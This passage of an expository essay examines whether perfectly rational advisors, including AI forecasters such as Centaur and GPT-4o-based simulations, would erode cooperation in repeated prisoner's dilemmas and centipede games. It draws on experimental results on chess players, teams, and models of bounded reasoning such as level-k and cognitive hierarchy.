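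Later work has shown that the best plan can be hard to find. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that in some games no efficient algorithm can find a plan whose payoff per round against a mean-based learner is within a fixed amount of the best possible, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This extends a 2025 result by Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman for one common learning algorithm. The result limits what a "perfectly rational" advisor could do in a game with very many moves, but gives little protection to someone playing a game with only two.

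The optimiser must also know something about the learner. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an optimiser with machine advice that might be wrong. An accurate simulator of the learner can greatly reduce the number of interactions she needs to find a nearly optimal commitment. But when the advice is a prediction of the learner's payoffs, she can't in general guarantee both a result close to the Stackelberg value if the prediction is right and low regret if it is wrong.

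### What a learner compares

The prisoner's dilemma is an exception to Deng and colleagues' guarantee, because cooperating is a dominated move. With the standard payoffs, every time a learner cooperates he adds exactly 2 points to his regret, since defecting would have earned 2 more against the same move. A no-regret learner must therefore defect in almost every round, whatever the optimiser does. The optimiser can't exploit him, and she does best by defecting too, which earns her an average of about 3.

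Press and Dyson's result seems to conflict with this because their learner makes a different comparison. He tries out strategies and observes how his average payoff changes. That change includes the effect of his moves on Rose's later moves, which ordinary regret ignores.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, proposed a measure of regret that accounts for how the opponent would have responded to different moves. They point out that when both players minimise ordinary regret in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, average play converges on mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players get higher payoffs, but each has high ordinary regret, because defecting would have given a higher payoff if the other's moves had stayed the same. Their regret is low under the new measure.

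A learner who counts the other player's replies can discover the value of cooperating with tit-for-tat, but he also becomes vulnerable to extortion. If Rose has fixed her rule as (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0), Colin's best strategy in hindsight is full cooperation, so an algorithm that minimised this kind of regret would lead him to give in.

### If both players have such advisors

Press and Dyson suggest that when Rose and Colin both know about zero-determinant strategies, they could agree to set each other's average to the mutual-cooperation payoff. With the standard payoffs, each could always cooperate after the other cooperates, and cooperate half the time after the other defects. Each would then average 5 points whatever they did, so neither could gain by defecting.

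But neither would lose by defecting. If Rose switched to her extortionate rule while Colin kept to the agreement, she would still average 5 and his average would fall to about 3.67. A purely selfish advisor would have no reason to recommend the switch or advise against it. The agreement is therefore less secure than one between two players using the earlier generous rule, under which each would lose by defecting.

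If both advisors choose only between the extortionate and generous rules, and neither can influence the other's choice, both should choose the generous rule, because it earns more against either rule. But an advisor who expects the other to adapt has a reason to commit to extortion first. If Colin then learns to cooperate fully, Rose averages 5.57 points per round with the extortionate rule and 5 with the generous one. Colin's advisor has the same incentive. If both commit to extortion, Rose and Colin end up with 3 points per round each, the same as if they had defected from the start.

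## Advice based on equilibrium or on how people really play

Two advisors can both compute exact best responses and still disagree about round 1, because one giving equilibrium advice assumes a perfectly rational partner, while one giving calibrated advice assumes a partner who plays as people really do. How much cooperation "perfectly rational advice" would remove depends heavily on which kind of advice is meant.

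### A population in which equilibrium advice is costly

Suppose you play a ten-round match with the standard payoffs against a randomly chosen partner. Of the partners, 40% never defect first, 20% plan to defect from round 10, 25% from round 9 and 15% from round 8. Once you defect, all of them defect until the end. Your total depends on your plan as follows.

| You defect from | Partner never defects first (40%) | Partner defects from round 10 (20%) | From round 9 (25%) | From round 8 (15%) | Your average |
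|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1** | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| **Round 7** | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| **Round 8** | 48 | 48 | 48 | 44 | 47.4 |
| **Round 9** | 50 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 47.8 |
| **Round 10** | 52 | 48 | 44 | 42 | 47.7 |
| **Never first** | 50 | 46 | 44 | 42 | 46.5 |

You do best by cooperating for eight rounds and then defecting. Following equilibrium advice earns you 34 points, which is 13.8 fewer (about 29%). You might never notice the loss, because an advisor that expected a perfectly rational partner would have forecast only 30.

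Putting off your first defection by one round gains you 2 points if your partner would have cooperated through the new round, and loses you 2 points if your partner first defects in the old round or the new one. Waiting from round 8 to round 9 raises your average score because 60% of partners would cooperate through round 9 and 40% first defect in round 8 or 9. Waiting from round 9 to round 10 lowers it because 40% would cooperate through round 10 and 45% first defect in round 9 or 10.

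People in this population average 47.2 points when they play each other without advice. Equilibrium advice would take away 13.2 points, while calibrated advice would add only 0.6. The economists Kagel and McGee also computed small gains from defecting earlier. A person who took the calibrated advice would stop cooperating in at most the last two rounds.

### Three ways to forecast a partner

An advisor with good records of ten-round matches could count how often people defect in each round. In a less familiar game, it would need a model of how people choose.

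In a *level-k* model, level-0 players follow a simple rule without thinking about the other player. Level-1 players best respond to level 0, level-2 players best respond to level 1, and so on. Suppose level 0 means cooperating until the partner defects. Level 1 then defects from round 10, level 2 from round 9, and level 10 from round 1. Under this assumption, the partners in the table would be 40% level 0, 20% level 1, 25% level 2 and 15% level 3. *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games*, which applies the idea to the centipede game, equates backward induction with a level of infinity.

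Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed the assumption about what more sophisticated players believe. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, a player who takes k steps of reasoning thinks that everyone else takes fewer, but correctly estimates how common each lower step is. The shares of players at each step follow a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average number of steps. An average of about 1.5 fitted many games, which puts 22% of people at step 0, 33% at step 1 and 25% at step 2.

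The difference between the cognitive hierarchy and level-k models matters a lot in a ten-round match. If step 0 again means cooperating until the partner defects, step-1 players defect from round 10 and step-2 players from round 9. In the cognitive hierarchy, players at step 3 and above also defect from round 9, because they know that many of their partners are at steps 0 and 1, which make up 56% of the population. In a level-k model, players defect earlier with each further step of reasoning.

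But this prediction depends on what the model assumes about step-0 players. Camerer and colleagues assumed that they choose at random, and called this a placeholder. If your partner chooses at random in every round, whatever you do, you gain nothing by cooperating, so step-1 players would defect from the start, and so would players at every higher step. An advisor that used the standard version of the model would predict that 78% of players follow the textbook solution, and would recommend it too.

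The third model, *quantal response*, lets players make mistakes but assumes that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−η × (expected payoff of A − expected payoff of B)))

When η is zero, the player chooses at random, and as η rises, she gets closer to always choosing the better option. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players also correctly anticipate how often the others will make mistakes.

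With the standard payoffs, defecting in round 10 always earns 2 points more than cooperating, so if η is 1, the model predicts that players cooperate 12% of the time in that round. Their earlier moves don't change this rate, so cooperating in round 9 brings no later benefit, and the predicted rate is 12% in every round. More noise would raise the rate, but never above 50%. Real players cooperate far more than that early in a match and far less at the end, so noise alone explains cooperation in this game poorly.

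It works better in the centipede, where a single mistake by the other player can make passing profitable. García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2019), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, found that level-k reasoning and quantal response could together explain most choices that departed from equilibrium, but that each explained the choices of different people. An advisor would therefore have to allow for several kinds of partner at once. Models based on preferences such as fairness added very little, which is evidence against the view that people pass because they want to, at least in the centipede.

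### What the advice would have earned

Camerer and colleagues tested how useful such forecasts are. For five sets of experimental games, they calculated what a player would have earned by best responding to a theory's forecast of the others' choices. They defined the theory's *economic value* as this amount minus what the participants actually earned. To keep the test fair, they estimated the average number of reasoning steps for each set from the other four.

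| Games | Participants' earnings | Gain from cognitive hierarchy advice | Gain from equilibrium advice | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games, set 1 | 195 | 13 | 5 | 48 |
| Matrix games, set 2 | 586 | 55 | 30 | 78 |
| Matrix games, set 3 | 264 | 22 | 15 | 42 |
| Games with random play in equilibrium | 328 | 132 | −17 | 380 |
| Market entry games | 118 | 10 | 2 | 58 |

The last column shows how much a player could have gained by knowing exactly how often the other participants chose each option. Cognitive hierarchy advice achieved 17% to 71% of that gain and beat equilibrium advice in all five sets.

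Equilibrium advice still helped in four of the five, and one of the matrix games shows why. The row player had an option that was best whatever the column player did, and 92% of row players chose it. The column player's equilibrium move was the best reply to that option, but 36% of column players chose something else. Given what the row players did, the equilibrium move earned about 65 on average and the alternative about 36. Equilibrium advice would have helped those column players a lot because it only required the row players to make an easy choice, and nearly all of them made it. By contrast, the advice to defect in round 1 of the ten-round match assumes that the partner has gone through the whole backward argument and is acting on it.

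None of the five sets was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the player who followed the advice was hypothetical. But some people already seem to make this kind of adjustment on their own. In two experiments with games in which players take turns, *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) found that experts took advantage of inexperienced opponents' weakness in backward induction. They did so both when they were told that the opponent was inexperienced and when they had to infer it from the opponent's earlier moves. The experts could do the backward reasoning themselves, but they departed from it because they expected that their opponents couldn't.

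### Models trained on human choices

Simple theories miss much of what is predictable about people. To measure how much, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected more than 90,000 decisions in 2,416 games with two players and two options each. They scored each theory on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for the accuracy of a neural network trained on the same data.

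Nash equilibrium scored 24%, while a model that combined level-1 reasoning, quantal response and a dislike of risk scored 82%. When Zhu and colleagues let a neural network adjust the depth of reasoning and the amount of noise for each game, the score rose to 97%. People's choices were noisier in games that were harder to work out, so an advisor that had measured their mistakes only in easy games would underestimate them in hard ones.

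All of these were single-round games. Participants met a new opponent each time and did not learn the results until the end, so the data contain no threats, reputations or last-round betrayals. A model that predicts such choices very well might still be bad at predicting when a partner will defect after seven rounds of cooperation.

Large language models can be used to forecast play in games that nobody has played. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason at various levels of a level-k hierarchy. They chose the mixture of instructions that best matched human play in a few known games, then tested it on 1,500 new games drawn at random from a set of 883,320. On average, the simulated players gave the moves people made 1.38 times as much probability as Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy did. The cognitive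 hierarchy did no better than equilibrium on this measure, so the ranking from Camerer and colleagues' five sets may not hold everywhere.

Manning and Horton also show that a forecaster can easily fit past data for the wrong reason. If people who divide $20 offer between $6 and $9, an instruction to offer a random amount in that range will fit the data perfectly but make no sense when there is only $5 to divide. The problem would show up only in a different game, because the instruction would also fit any $20 data held back as a test.

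*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues, presents Centaur, the most ambitious model of human choice so far. Centaur is Meta's Llama 3.1 language model, trained further on 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. It predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. It also did well in some experiments that were not in its training data, including one set of economic games.

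But predicting the next choice is easier than forecasting a whole match. Suppose your partner cooperates through round 8 and then defects twice. A forecaster that always expects the partner to repeat their last move will be right in eight of the nine rounds from 2 to 10. Its one mistake is in round 9, when the partner first defects. Before the match, though, it would have predicted that a cooperative partner would cooperate to the end.

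Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a problem of this kind in Centaur. In one task, a player repeatedly chooses between two options, and halfway through, the option that was rewarded less often starts being rewarded more often. Centaur predicted individual choices well, but when it generated a whole sequence by itself, it switched only weakly to the better option, and in some runs it never switched. The comparison here was with a standard learning model rather than with people. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted and imitated people better than Centaur did.

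The two groups disagree about a third task, which measures whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, running by itself, earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it didn't explore more when more choices remained. Both could be right, because a simulation can match people's average earnings without reacting to the length of the task as they do. An advisor for a match of known length would need a simulation that reproduces that reaction.

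It would also need a forecaster that takes the payoffs into account. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports a test on four tasks in which researchers at Zhejiang University deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the sequence of responses. It did worse without the real instructions, so it made some use of them. But a forecaster that mostly extrapolated from past moves could miss an effect like the one in Embrey and colleagues' eight-round matches, where payoffs strongly affected first-round cooperation.

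### If the forecast is wrong

Small forecasting errors reduce the client's score only slightly in the ten-round match. If 45% of partners never defected first, rather than 40%, and 15% defected from round 10, rather than 20%, the best plan would be to defect from round 10 instead of round 9. A client still advised to defect from round 9 would score a tenth of a point less.

If partners still use threshold strategies, the cooperative plan loses fairly few points compared with always defecting, even when the forecast is badly wrong. It loses 2 points against a partner who defects from the start. The largest loss is 4 points, against a partner who cooperates once and then defects from round 2 (30 points instead of 34). The gain if the forecast is right is 13.8 points, so an advisor doesn't need much confidence in its records to act on them.

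Computer scientists who write poker programs have studied this trade-off, because a program that exploits an opponent's habits can be exploited if it has misjudged them. One compromise is the *restricted Nash response*. The program assumes that with probability p the opponent will play as the records predict, and will otherwise play the best reply to the program's own strategy. This is ordinary calibrated advice when p is 1 and an equilibrium strategy when p is 0.

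In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in poker, the best reply to you need not be the one that hurts you most, so it matters what the free opponent wants. A hostile opponent, who only wanted to lower your score, would defect throughout. Cooperating until round 9 would then be worth more than always defecting as long as p was above about 13%. A selfish opponent who guessed your plan would do much less damage, because her best reply would be to cooperate until round 8 and defect from then on, just before you. You would earn 42 points, compared with the 34 that equilibrium advice earns in the example.

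*Safe exploitation* is a stricter compromise. The program may take advantage of an opponent's weaknesses only if it can still guarantee the amount that safe play would have earned, so it risks only what the opponent's mistakes have already given it. In the ten-round match, always defecting guarantees 30 points. Cooperating in round 1 would lower the guarantee to 28, so a strictly safe advisor must recommend defecting. If the partner cooperates in that round, you are 4 points ahead of the guarantee and could cooperate twice while still being sure of 30, but by then every partner in the example has started defecting for good. Strict safety therefore earns the same 34 points as equilibrium advice. An advisor that accepted a guarantee of 28 could recommend the plan that earns 47.8.

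A cautious advisor could therefore end cooperation just by insisting on a guarantee of 30 points rather than 28, without believing that anyone is perfectly rational.

### When the records go out of date

A forecast based on past play can also become outdated within a few matches. In Embrey and colleagues' easy eight-round game, the best round in which to start defecting moved about two rounds earlier as people gained experience. In the last match, an advisor that relied on records from the first would have recommended a round that was too late. *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* allows for such changes by having players revise their guesses about others' rules as they watch them play, and an advisor could do the same.

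Advice would also change how the population plays. If everyone in the example who now defects from round 8, 9 or 10 took the calibrated advice, they would all defect from round 9, and the best reply would then be to defect from round 8. A forecaster trained on people without advisors might also be slow to recognise the new pattern. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict moves in four economic games, it was right 64% of the time for human players but only 35% of the time for an artificial player with matching overall statistics. People had shown the same weakness in the original study, so Binz and colleagues counted this as a sign that Centaur was human-like. The same weakness would handicap an advisor whose client was playing someone who also had an advisor.

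Better records would let the advisor keep up with changes in how people play, but it would still recommend cooperating in the early rounds only while enough partners were doing the same.

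## Whether universal advice creates common knowledge of rationality

If everyone had an advisor and everyone knew it, records of unadvised play would be out of date. Rose's advisor would have to predict what Colin's advisor would recommend, and vice versa. The backward argument might then apply, because both players' rationality would seem to be common knowledge.

The conclusion that universal advice would end cooperation depends on two steps, either of which could fail. Giving everyone an advisor must create common knowledge of rationality, and that common knowledge must lead to defection.

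### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that in games of *perfect information*, play follows the backward argument if the players' rationality is common knowledge. In such games, players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The centipede is one example. The repeated prisoner's dilemma isn't, because both players choose at the same time in each round, but the reasoning is much the same. In the reputation model, for instance, both players defect from the moment Rose's rationality becomes common knowledge.

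In Aumann's sense, a player is rational at a turn if she doesn't know of any plan that would earn her more from that turn on. The 1995 theorem requires players to be rational at every turn, even turns they know play will never reach. Aumann explained this with a chess example, which Bilal (2019) quotes in *Counterfactual conditional analysis using the Centipede Game Paradox*. It can be true that pushing a pawn would trap Black's queen, even if White never pushes it.

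If Rita's and Bruce's rationality is common knowledge in the Caltech centipede, she therefore takes her 40 cents on turn 1.

Aumann's theorem is correct. Capretta proved it again in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* using Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The dispute is over Aumann's assumptions and whether a player could use the theorem to choose a move.

### What to believe after a surprising move

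Suppose Rita passes on turn 1. Bruce needs to predict what she will do on turn 3 before he can choose. But his only basis for a prediction was the assumption that her rationality was common knowledge, and her pass contradicts that assumption.

The economist Philip Reny argued that players may share a belief in rationality at the start but can't keep it after a first pass. Later play then need not follow the backward argument, so the first pass may itself be rational, as Levitt, List and Sadoff explain in *Checkmate* (2009). The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri also thought that assuming this shared belief left players unable to work out their best move after a deviation. In *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988), she tried to base the backward argument on a weaker assumption.

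The economist Ken Binmore pressed the point hardest. To decide whether taking is rational on turn 1, Rita has to compare it with passing, and what she gets by passing depends on how Bruce would explain it. If he thought she had passed by mistake, he would expect her to take on turn 3, so he would take the money on turn 2. If he thought she was someone who tends to pass, he would pass too. Binmore complained that Aumann had no theory of mistakes to determine which explanation Bruce would choose.

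The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made a similar objection formally. He defines players as rational at a turn if they would choose well given the beliefs they would have on reaching it. A surprising move can change those beliefs, so players can be rational at every turn, and have common knowledge of this, without following the backward argument. Aumann's model in effect keeps Bruce's opinion of Rita fixed while Bruce considers what she would do next.

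In his reply to Binmore, which Bilal summarises, Aumann separated rationality from common knowledge of rationality. A rational player may pass if she expects the other player to pass, and could be right to stay in until quite late. A pass therefore shows only that common knowledge of rationality was missing. Aumann also objected to the form of Binmore's argument, comparing it to accepting a proof that p implies q, supposing that p is true and q false, and concluding that p must be false. His 1998 proof for the centipede avoided the disputed "would" by assuming rationality only at the turns that play reaches.

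Binmore objected that we can't say whether it is rational not to pass unless we can say something about what happens after a pass.

Aumann and Binmore were mostly answering different questions. Aumann's theorem correctly describes what happens when certain conditions hold. Binmore asked how a player should decide, which an advisor must also work out. Before recommending that Rita take 40 cents, her advisor must estimate what Bruce's would recommend if she passed. Advisors have one advantage over people, because their makers could publish their whole plan, including what they would recommend after an unexpected move. If everyone could read that Bruce's advisor always recommends taking, regardless of earlier moves, Rita would know that passing would leave her with 20 cents.

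Without such a plan, even complete certainty about each other's rationality isn't enough. Asheim (1999) contrasts Aumann's theorem with the opposite conclusion, reached by Elchanan Ben-Porath. Ben-Porath replaced knowledge with certainty, meaning a belief held with probability 1, which can be false even though knowledge can't.

Suppose Bruce is certain that Rita will take on turn 1, and Rita is certain that he would pass if she didn't. She passes. Bruce now has to form a new opinion of her, which the rules of probability don't determine. If he thinks the chance that she will pass again is above one in seven, he does best by passing, and she then takes $1.60. Neither reasoned badly, and at the start each could be certain that the other was rational, certain that the other was certain of this, and so on without end.

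### How little doubt is enough

Kreps and colleagues' 1982 paper also gives an example of how close two players can come to common knowledge and still cooperate. The example has four possible states of the world, and neither player can always tell which one is true.

| State | Rose is | Rose can't tell it from | Colin can't tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Committed to tit-for-tat | – | State 2 |
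| 2 | Rational | State 3 | State 1 |
| 3 | Rational | State 2 | State 4 |
| 4 | Rational | – | State 3 |

State 4 is almost certainly the true one. In that state, Rose is rational, and Colin knows this because he has narrowed the state down to 3 or 4 and she is rational in both. Rose knows that he knows. But Colin thinks the state might be 3. If it were, Rose would think it might be 2, where Colin would be unsure whether she is rational. So Colin isn't sure that Rose knows that he knows she is rational.

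Kreps and colleagues say that this is enough to keep both players cooperating until near the end of a long match. In state 2, Colin has a real doubt, so a rational Rose imitates tit-for-tat. In state 3, Colin isn't fooled, but Rose imitates tit-for-tat anyway because she thinks he might be. He plays along because her pretence benefits him too. In state 4, Rose knows that he isn't fooled, but she also knows that he will act as if he were, in case she hasn't realised, so she continues.

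They add that the chain of states could be extended forever, with each extra state adding another layer of "she knows that he knows" without reaching common knowledge. This stops the backward argument only if the match is long enough to need more layers than the players have. A ten-round match needs only nine, so players with all nine could complete the argument without common knowledge.

Giving out information privately can easily lead to state 4. Suppose a company sells Rose an advisor, emails Colin to tell him, and then emails Rose to say that Colin knows. Both have received accurate information, but Colin doesn't know that Rose got the second email.

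The company could send him a third email, and then tell Rose about that one. In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989), the players' computers do this automatically. Two players each choose A or B. A is usually the right choice, but in a less likely situation, B is. Suppose both players get 10 if both make the right choice, a player who chooses B alone loses 20, and every other payoff is zero. Only the first player learns the situation. If B is right, her computer sends a message to the other player's computer, which confirms receipt, and her computer then confirms the confirmation. This continues until a message gets lost, which happens to one in every hundred.

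A player who has received no messages chooses A, because the situation is most likely the usual one. Now suppose your computer has sent ten messages and received no reply to the last one. Either your message or the reply got lost. Your message is slightly more likely to have been lost, since there could be a reply to lose only if it had arrived. If it was lost, the other player is one step behind you. So if players one step behind you choose A, choosing B would lose you 20 slightly more than half the time and gain you at most 10 otherwise, which makes A the better choice. The same reasoning applies at every step, so nobody ever chooses B, even after a hundred confirmations.

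Rubinstein found this hard to reconcile with intuition, and most people would surely choose B after a dozen messages. But exact advisors would follow every step of the argument, so small gaps in what players know about each other could matter more to them than to us. The missing layer of knowledge lowers both players' payoffs in the mail game, but it lets them keep cooperating in a long prisoner's dilemma.

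Doubt about the length of a match can have the same effect. In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Neyman considers rational players who always know the number of rounds to within one and nearly always know it exactly. Each also knows that the other knows it, and so on, through a number of layers that grows with the length of the match. For example, if there is a 99% chance that they know the exact length of a 1,000-round match, that knowledge can be ten layers deep. Full cooperation can still be approximated in equilibrium, because the length isn't common knowledge. An experimenter can make the length common knowledge by announcing that there will be ten rounds, but two neighbours or business partners seldom have a last round that both could name, so universal advice might not end their cooperation.

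### What would have to be public

Capretta opens his paper with an old puzzle about a country where nobody is allowed to know the colour of her own eyes. In the usual version, a woman who works out her eye colour must leave that night. Suppose exactly two women have green eyes. Each can see the other's, so both know that someone has green eyes, and neither leaves. Then a visitor announces to everyone that at least one person has green eyes. Each of the two now reasons that if her own eyes are not green, the other sees no green eyes and will leave that night. When nobody leaves, both realise their own eyes are green, and they leave the next night. If the visitor had whispered the same sentence to each woman separately, nobody would have left.

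Telling people privately that everyone has an advisor is like the whisper. For rationality to become common knowledge in a ten-round match, all of the following would have to be public:

- Everyone has an advisor that computes exact best responses.
- Everyone follows it in every round, including after a surprise.
- Every advisor cares only about its client's material payoff.
- Everyone faces the stated payoffs and number of rounds.
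- Everyone knows all this about everyone else, and knows that the others know it, for as many layers as the backward argument needs.

An announcement could probably establish the first of these. The second depends on whether people follow their advice, and even a few exceptions matter. Suppose everyone knows that 5% of players ignore their advisors and cooperate until their partner defects. Always defecting is still an equilibrium for the others, because 5% is below the 10% at which opening with cooperation starts to earn more than defecting. But at the standard payoffs, the equations in Cooper and colleagues' paper also allow an equilibrium in which all the players who follow their advice cooperate in round 1, 79% of them cooperate in round 2, and each can expect about 35 points, compared with 30 from constant defection.

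The third condition may be the hardest to establish. A client who feels guilty about betraying cooperators could tell the advisor to take this into account, and nobody else would see the instruction. A selfish client would want others to believe she had given it too, so they couldn't rely on a client's word.

How much difference publicity makes is clearest when advice is universal but secret. Take the population from the earlier example, in which calibrated advice is to cooperate for eight rounds and then defect. If Rose and Colin both have secret advisors, each expects an ordinary partner and gets this advice. They cooperate through round 8 and earn 46 points each. Now suppose that someone publicly announces all the facts on the list. Both players defect from the start and earn 30. The announcement costs each of them 16 points, although neither reasons any better than before. (Secret advice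 wouldn't stay secret forever, because the records would soon show a lot of people defecting in round 9.)

If Colin alone has an advisor, which is selfish and visible to everyone, the effect on cooperation depends on what he doubts about Rose. If he thinks she may be committed to tit-for-tat, the advisor changes nothing, because the 1982 model already assumes that nobody doubts his rationality. If he knows she can choose freely and only wonders whether she enjoys mutual cooperation, cooperation unravels, because that version of the model requires each player to have this doubt about the other.

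### Chess players in the centipede

Expert chess players are used to reasoning backward and know that other experts are too, so their play in the centipede game is a rough test of what happens when players are publicly known to reason well.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, ran the first such test at chess tournaments in Spain. Bilal reports 422 players, 41 of them Grandmasters, the highest title in chess. Each played once, in a separate room from their partner, and the two texted each other their moves. The game had six turns. The first player could take 4 and leave 1 for the other, and the piles doubled with every pass, as in the Caltech game.

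Sixty-nine percent of chess players who moved first took the money immediately, as did all 26 Grandmasters who moved first. Only 7.5% of students did so in a single game, according to *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a tutorial that uses the original data.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij then brought chess players and students into the laboratory for ten games each, always with a new opponent. Chess players quickly converged on taking on the first turn when they played each other, but students did not. Games between students and chess players ended on the first turn ten times as often as games between students. Chess players also took on the first turn less often against students than against other chess players.

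The students who faced chess players had no special training in backward reasoning, but their opponents' reputation was enough to change how they played, without common knowledge of anyone's rationality. As in the Caltech game, a player does better by taking once the chance that the opponent will take next is above six in seven. A widespread belief that advised players take early could therefore end most passing, even without the deeper layers of common knowledge.

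In 2008, Levitt and colleagues repeated the field experiment with 206 chess players at two American tournaments. They used the same payoffs and found almost the opposite result.

| First player | Took at once in Spain | Took at once in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |
| International Masters | 22 of 29 | 0 of 12 |
| Other masters | 11 of 15 | 2 of 32 |
| Everyone else | about 61% | 2 of 42 |
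| **All** | **69%** | **3.9%** |

(The 61% follows from the other figures for Spain.)

The American players passed so often that nearly 45% of games reached the fifth turn. Seven of the 19 players who reached the last turn passed there too, losing $64 each when passing could no longer gain them anything.

Levitt and colleagues also tested the same people's backward reasoning with "race to 100", a game in which players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. Fairness and trust don't matter, because one player's win is the other's loss. If players can add from 1 to 9, the second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. In 57% of pairs, a player found this solution by the total of 10. When players could add from 1 to 10, the winning totals were 1, 12, 23 and so on, up to 89, and a player found the solution at the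 first opportunity in only 13% of pairs. So even chess experts could easily miss a backward argument in an unfamiliar form.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version of the race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed on their first turn. The worst reasoners passed about as often as the best, so an inability to reason backward doesn't explain why these chess players passed.

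It isn't clear why the two chess experiments disagree so sharply. Stakes are unlikely to be the reason, because both experiments used the same payoffs. Stakes can matter a lot, though. In a three-player centipede experiment by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues, which Bilal describes, 39% of games ended on the first move when the stakes were very high and under 3% when they were low.

The Americans played all their games with the same partner, but this can't explain much either. Players who started with the centipede game didn't know other games would follow, yet only 1.9% of those pairs stopped on the first turn.

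What players knew about their partners may matter more. In Spain, they knew they were facing another chess player. In the American experiment, they didn't know who their partner was, although Levitt and colleagues think most assumed it was someone from the tournament. This is a real difference in public knowledge, but it seems small for a gap between 69% and 4%.

Levitt and colleagues suggest that their players were used to cooperating. Chess players sometimes agree on a draw before a late-round game when it suits both, or arrange to split the prize money 60–40 between winner and loser. One Grandmaster, who guessed that his partner was another player from the tournament, said, "this man is my friend. I can trust him," and passed until the last turn. Spanish tournaments may have had similar customs, though, so this explanation is only a guess.

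Expectations could also have turned a small initial difference into a large one. In the United States, 90% of second players passed. First players who passed earned an average of $44.85, compared with $4 for taking at once, so an exact advisor with those records would have told a Grandmaster to pass. If players in Spain expected others to take, their best response was to take at once, which left almost no games in which they could have found out that they were wrong. Eleven of the International Masters and Federation Masters there passed on the first turn. Eight of their partners then took the money, leaving those first players with 2 each. The other three partners passed, and the first players then took 16. The eleven averaged 5.8, more than the 4 they had turned down. Eleven games are too few to show that passing was the better choice in Spain, but they give no reason to think the Grandmasters'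 choice was obviously right.

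## Teams as a test of better reasoning

Chess players may differ from other people in more than their ability to reason backward, which makes their play hard to interpret. Teams allow a cleaner test because researchers can recruit students from one pool, have some decide alone and others in groups of two or three, and compare how much they cooperate.

Team discussion corrects mistakes much as an advisor would. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) distinguishes problems with a checkable answer from matters of judgment. Groups usually do better than individuals on the first kind, especially if members recognise the solution as soon as someone says it. Psychologists call this "truth wins". It seems to apply to the fact that nobody can repay cooperation in round 10, which is easy to overlook but hard to dispute once a teammate points it out.

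Groups don't always reason better than individuals. Kugler and colleagues describe one experiment in which discussion reduced overconfidence by 24%, and another in which groups were more willing than individuals to invest further in a failing project. A team is at best somewhat better at reasoning than its average member, and still far from perfectly rational.

### Teams in other games

In *Individual and Group Decisions in the Centipede Game*, Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer (2002) had individuals play against individuals and groups of three play against groups of three. The pot grew with each pass in one experiment and stayed the same size in the other. In both experiments, groups took the money significantly earlier than individuals, although neither groups nor individuals completely followed the textbook solution.

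As in Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, a player who passes when the pot is fixed is more likely to be making a mistake than being kind. Kugler and colleagues take the fixed-pot results as evidence that groups were both less altruistic and less prone to reasoning errors.

Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) reviewed experiments on the centipede game and listed whether the players are groups or individuals among the strongest influences on how long they keep passing. They thought concern for others best explained passing. If so, groups may stop earlier mainly because they care less about the other side.

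The same tendency appears in many other games. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) concluded from a broader set of experiments that groups are more likely than individuals to make the choices standard game theory predicts. Kugler and colleagues reached much the same conclusion, with some exceptions.

A guessing game shows most clearly how groups come to make more rational choices. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess 33. If everyone worked that out, the best guess would be 22, and so on down to the equilibrium, which is zero. In the first round, groups chose about the same numbers as individuals, but in the next three rounds they chose lower ones. When groups and individuals played each other, the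 groups earned more. Talking helped groups learn from earlier rounds, but it didn't lead them through the whole argument at the start.

### Why groups defect more in single matches

Social psychologists found long ago that groups defect more often than individuals in prisoner's dilemmas, which they call the *discontinuity effect*. Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed the evidence for it in *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003). Kugler and colleagues describe three explanations, none of which requires groups to reason better than individuals.

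- **Fear.** Groups expect other groups to be greedy, so they defect to protect themselves.
- **Greed.** Members support each other in acting selfishly on the group's behalf.
- **Anonymity.** The other side can't tell which member proposed defecting, so nobody has to answer for it.

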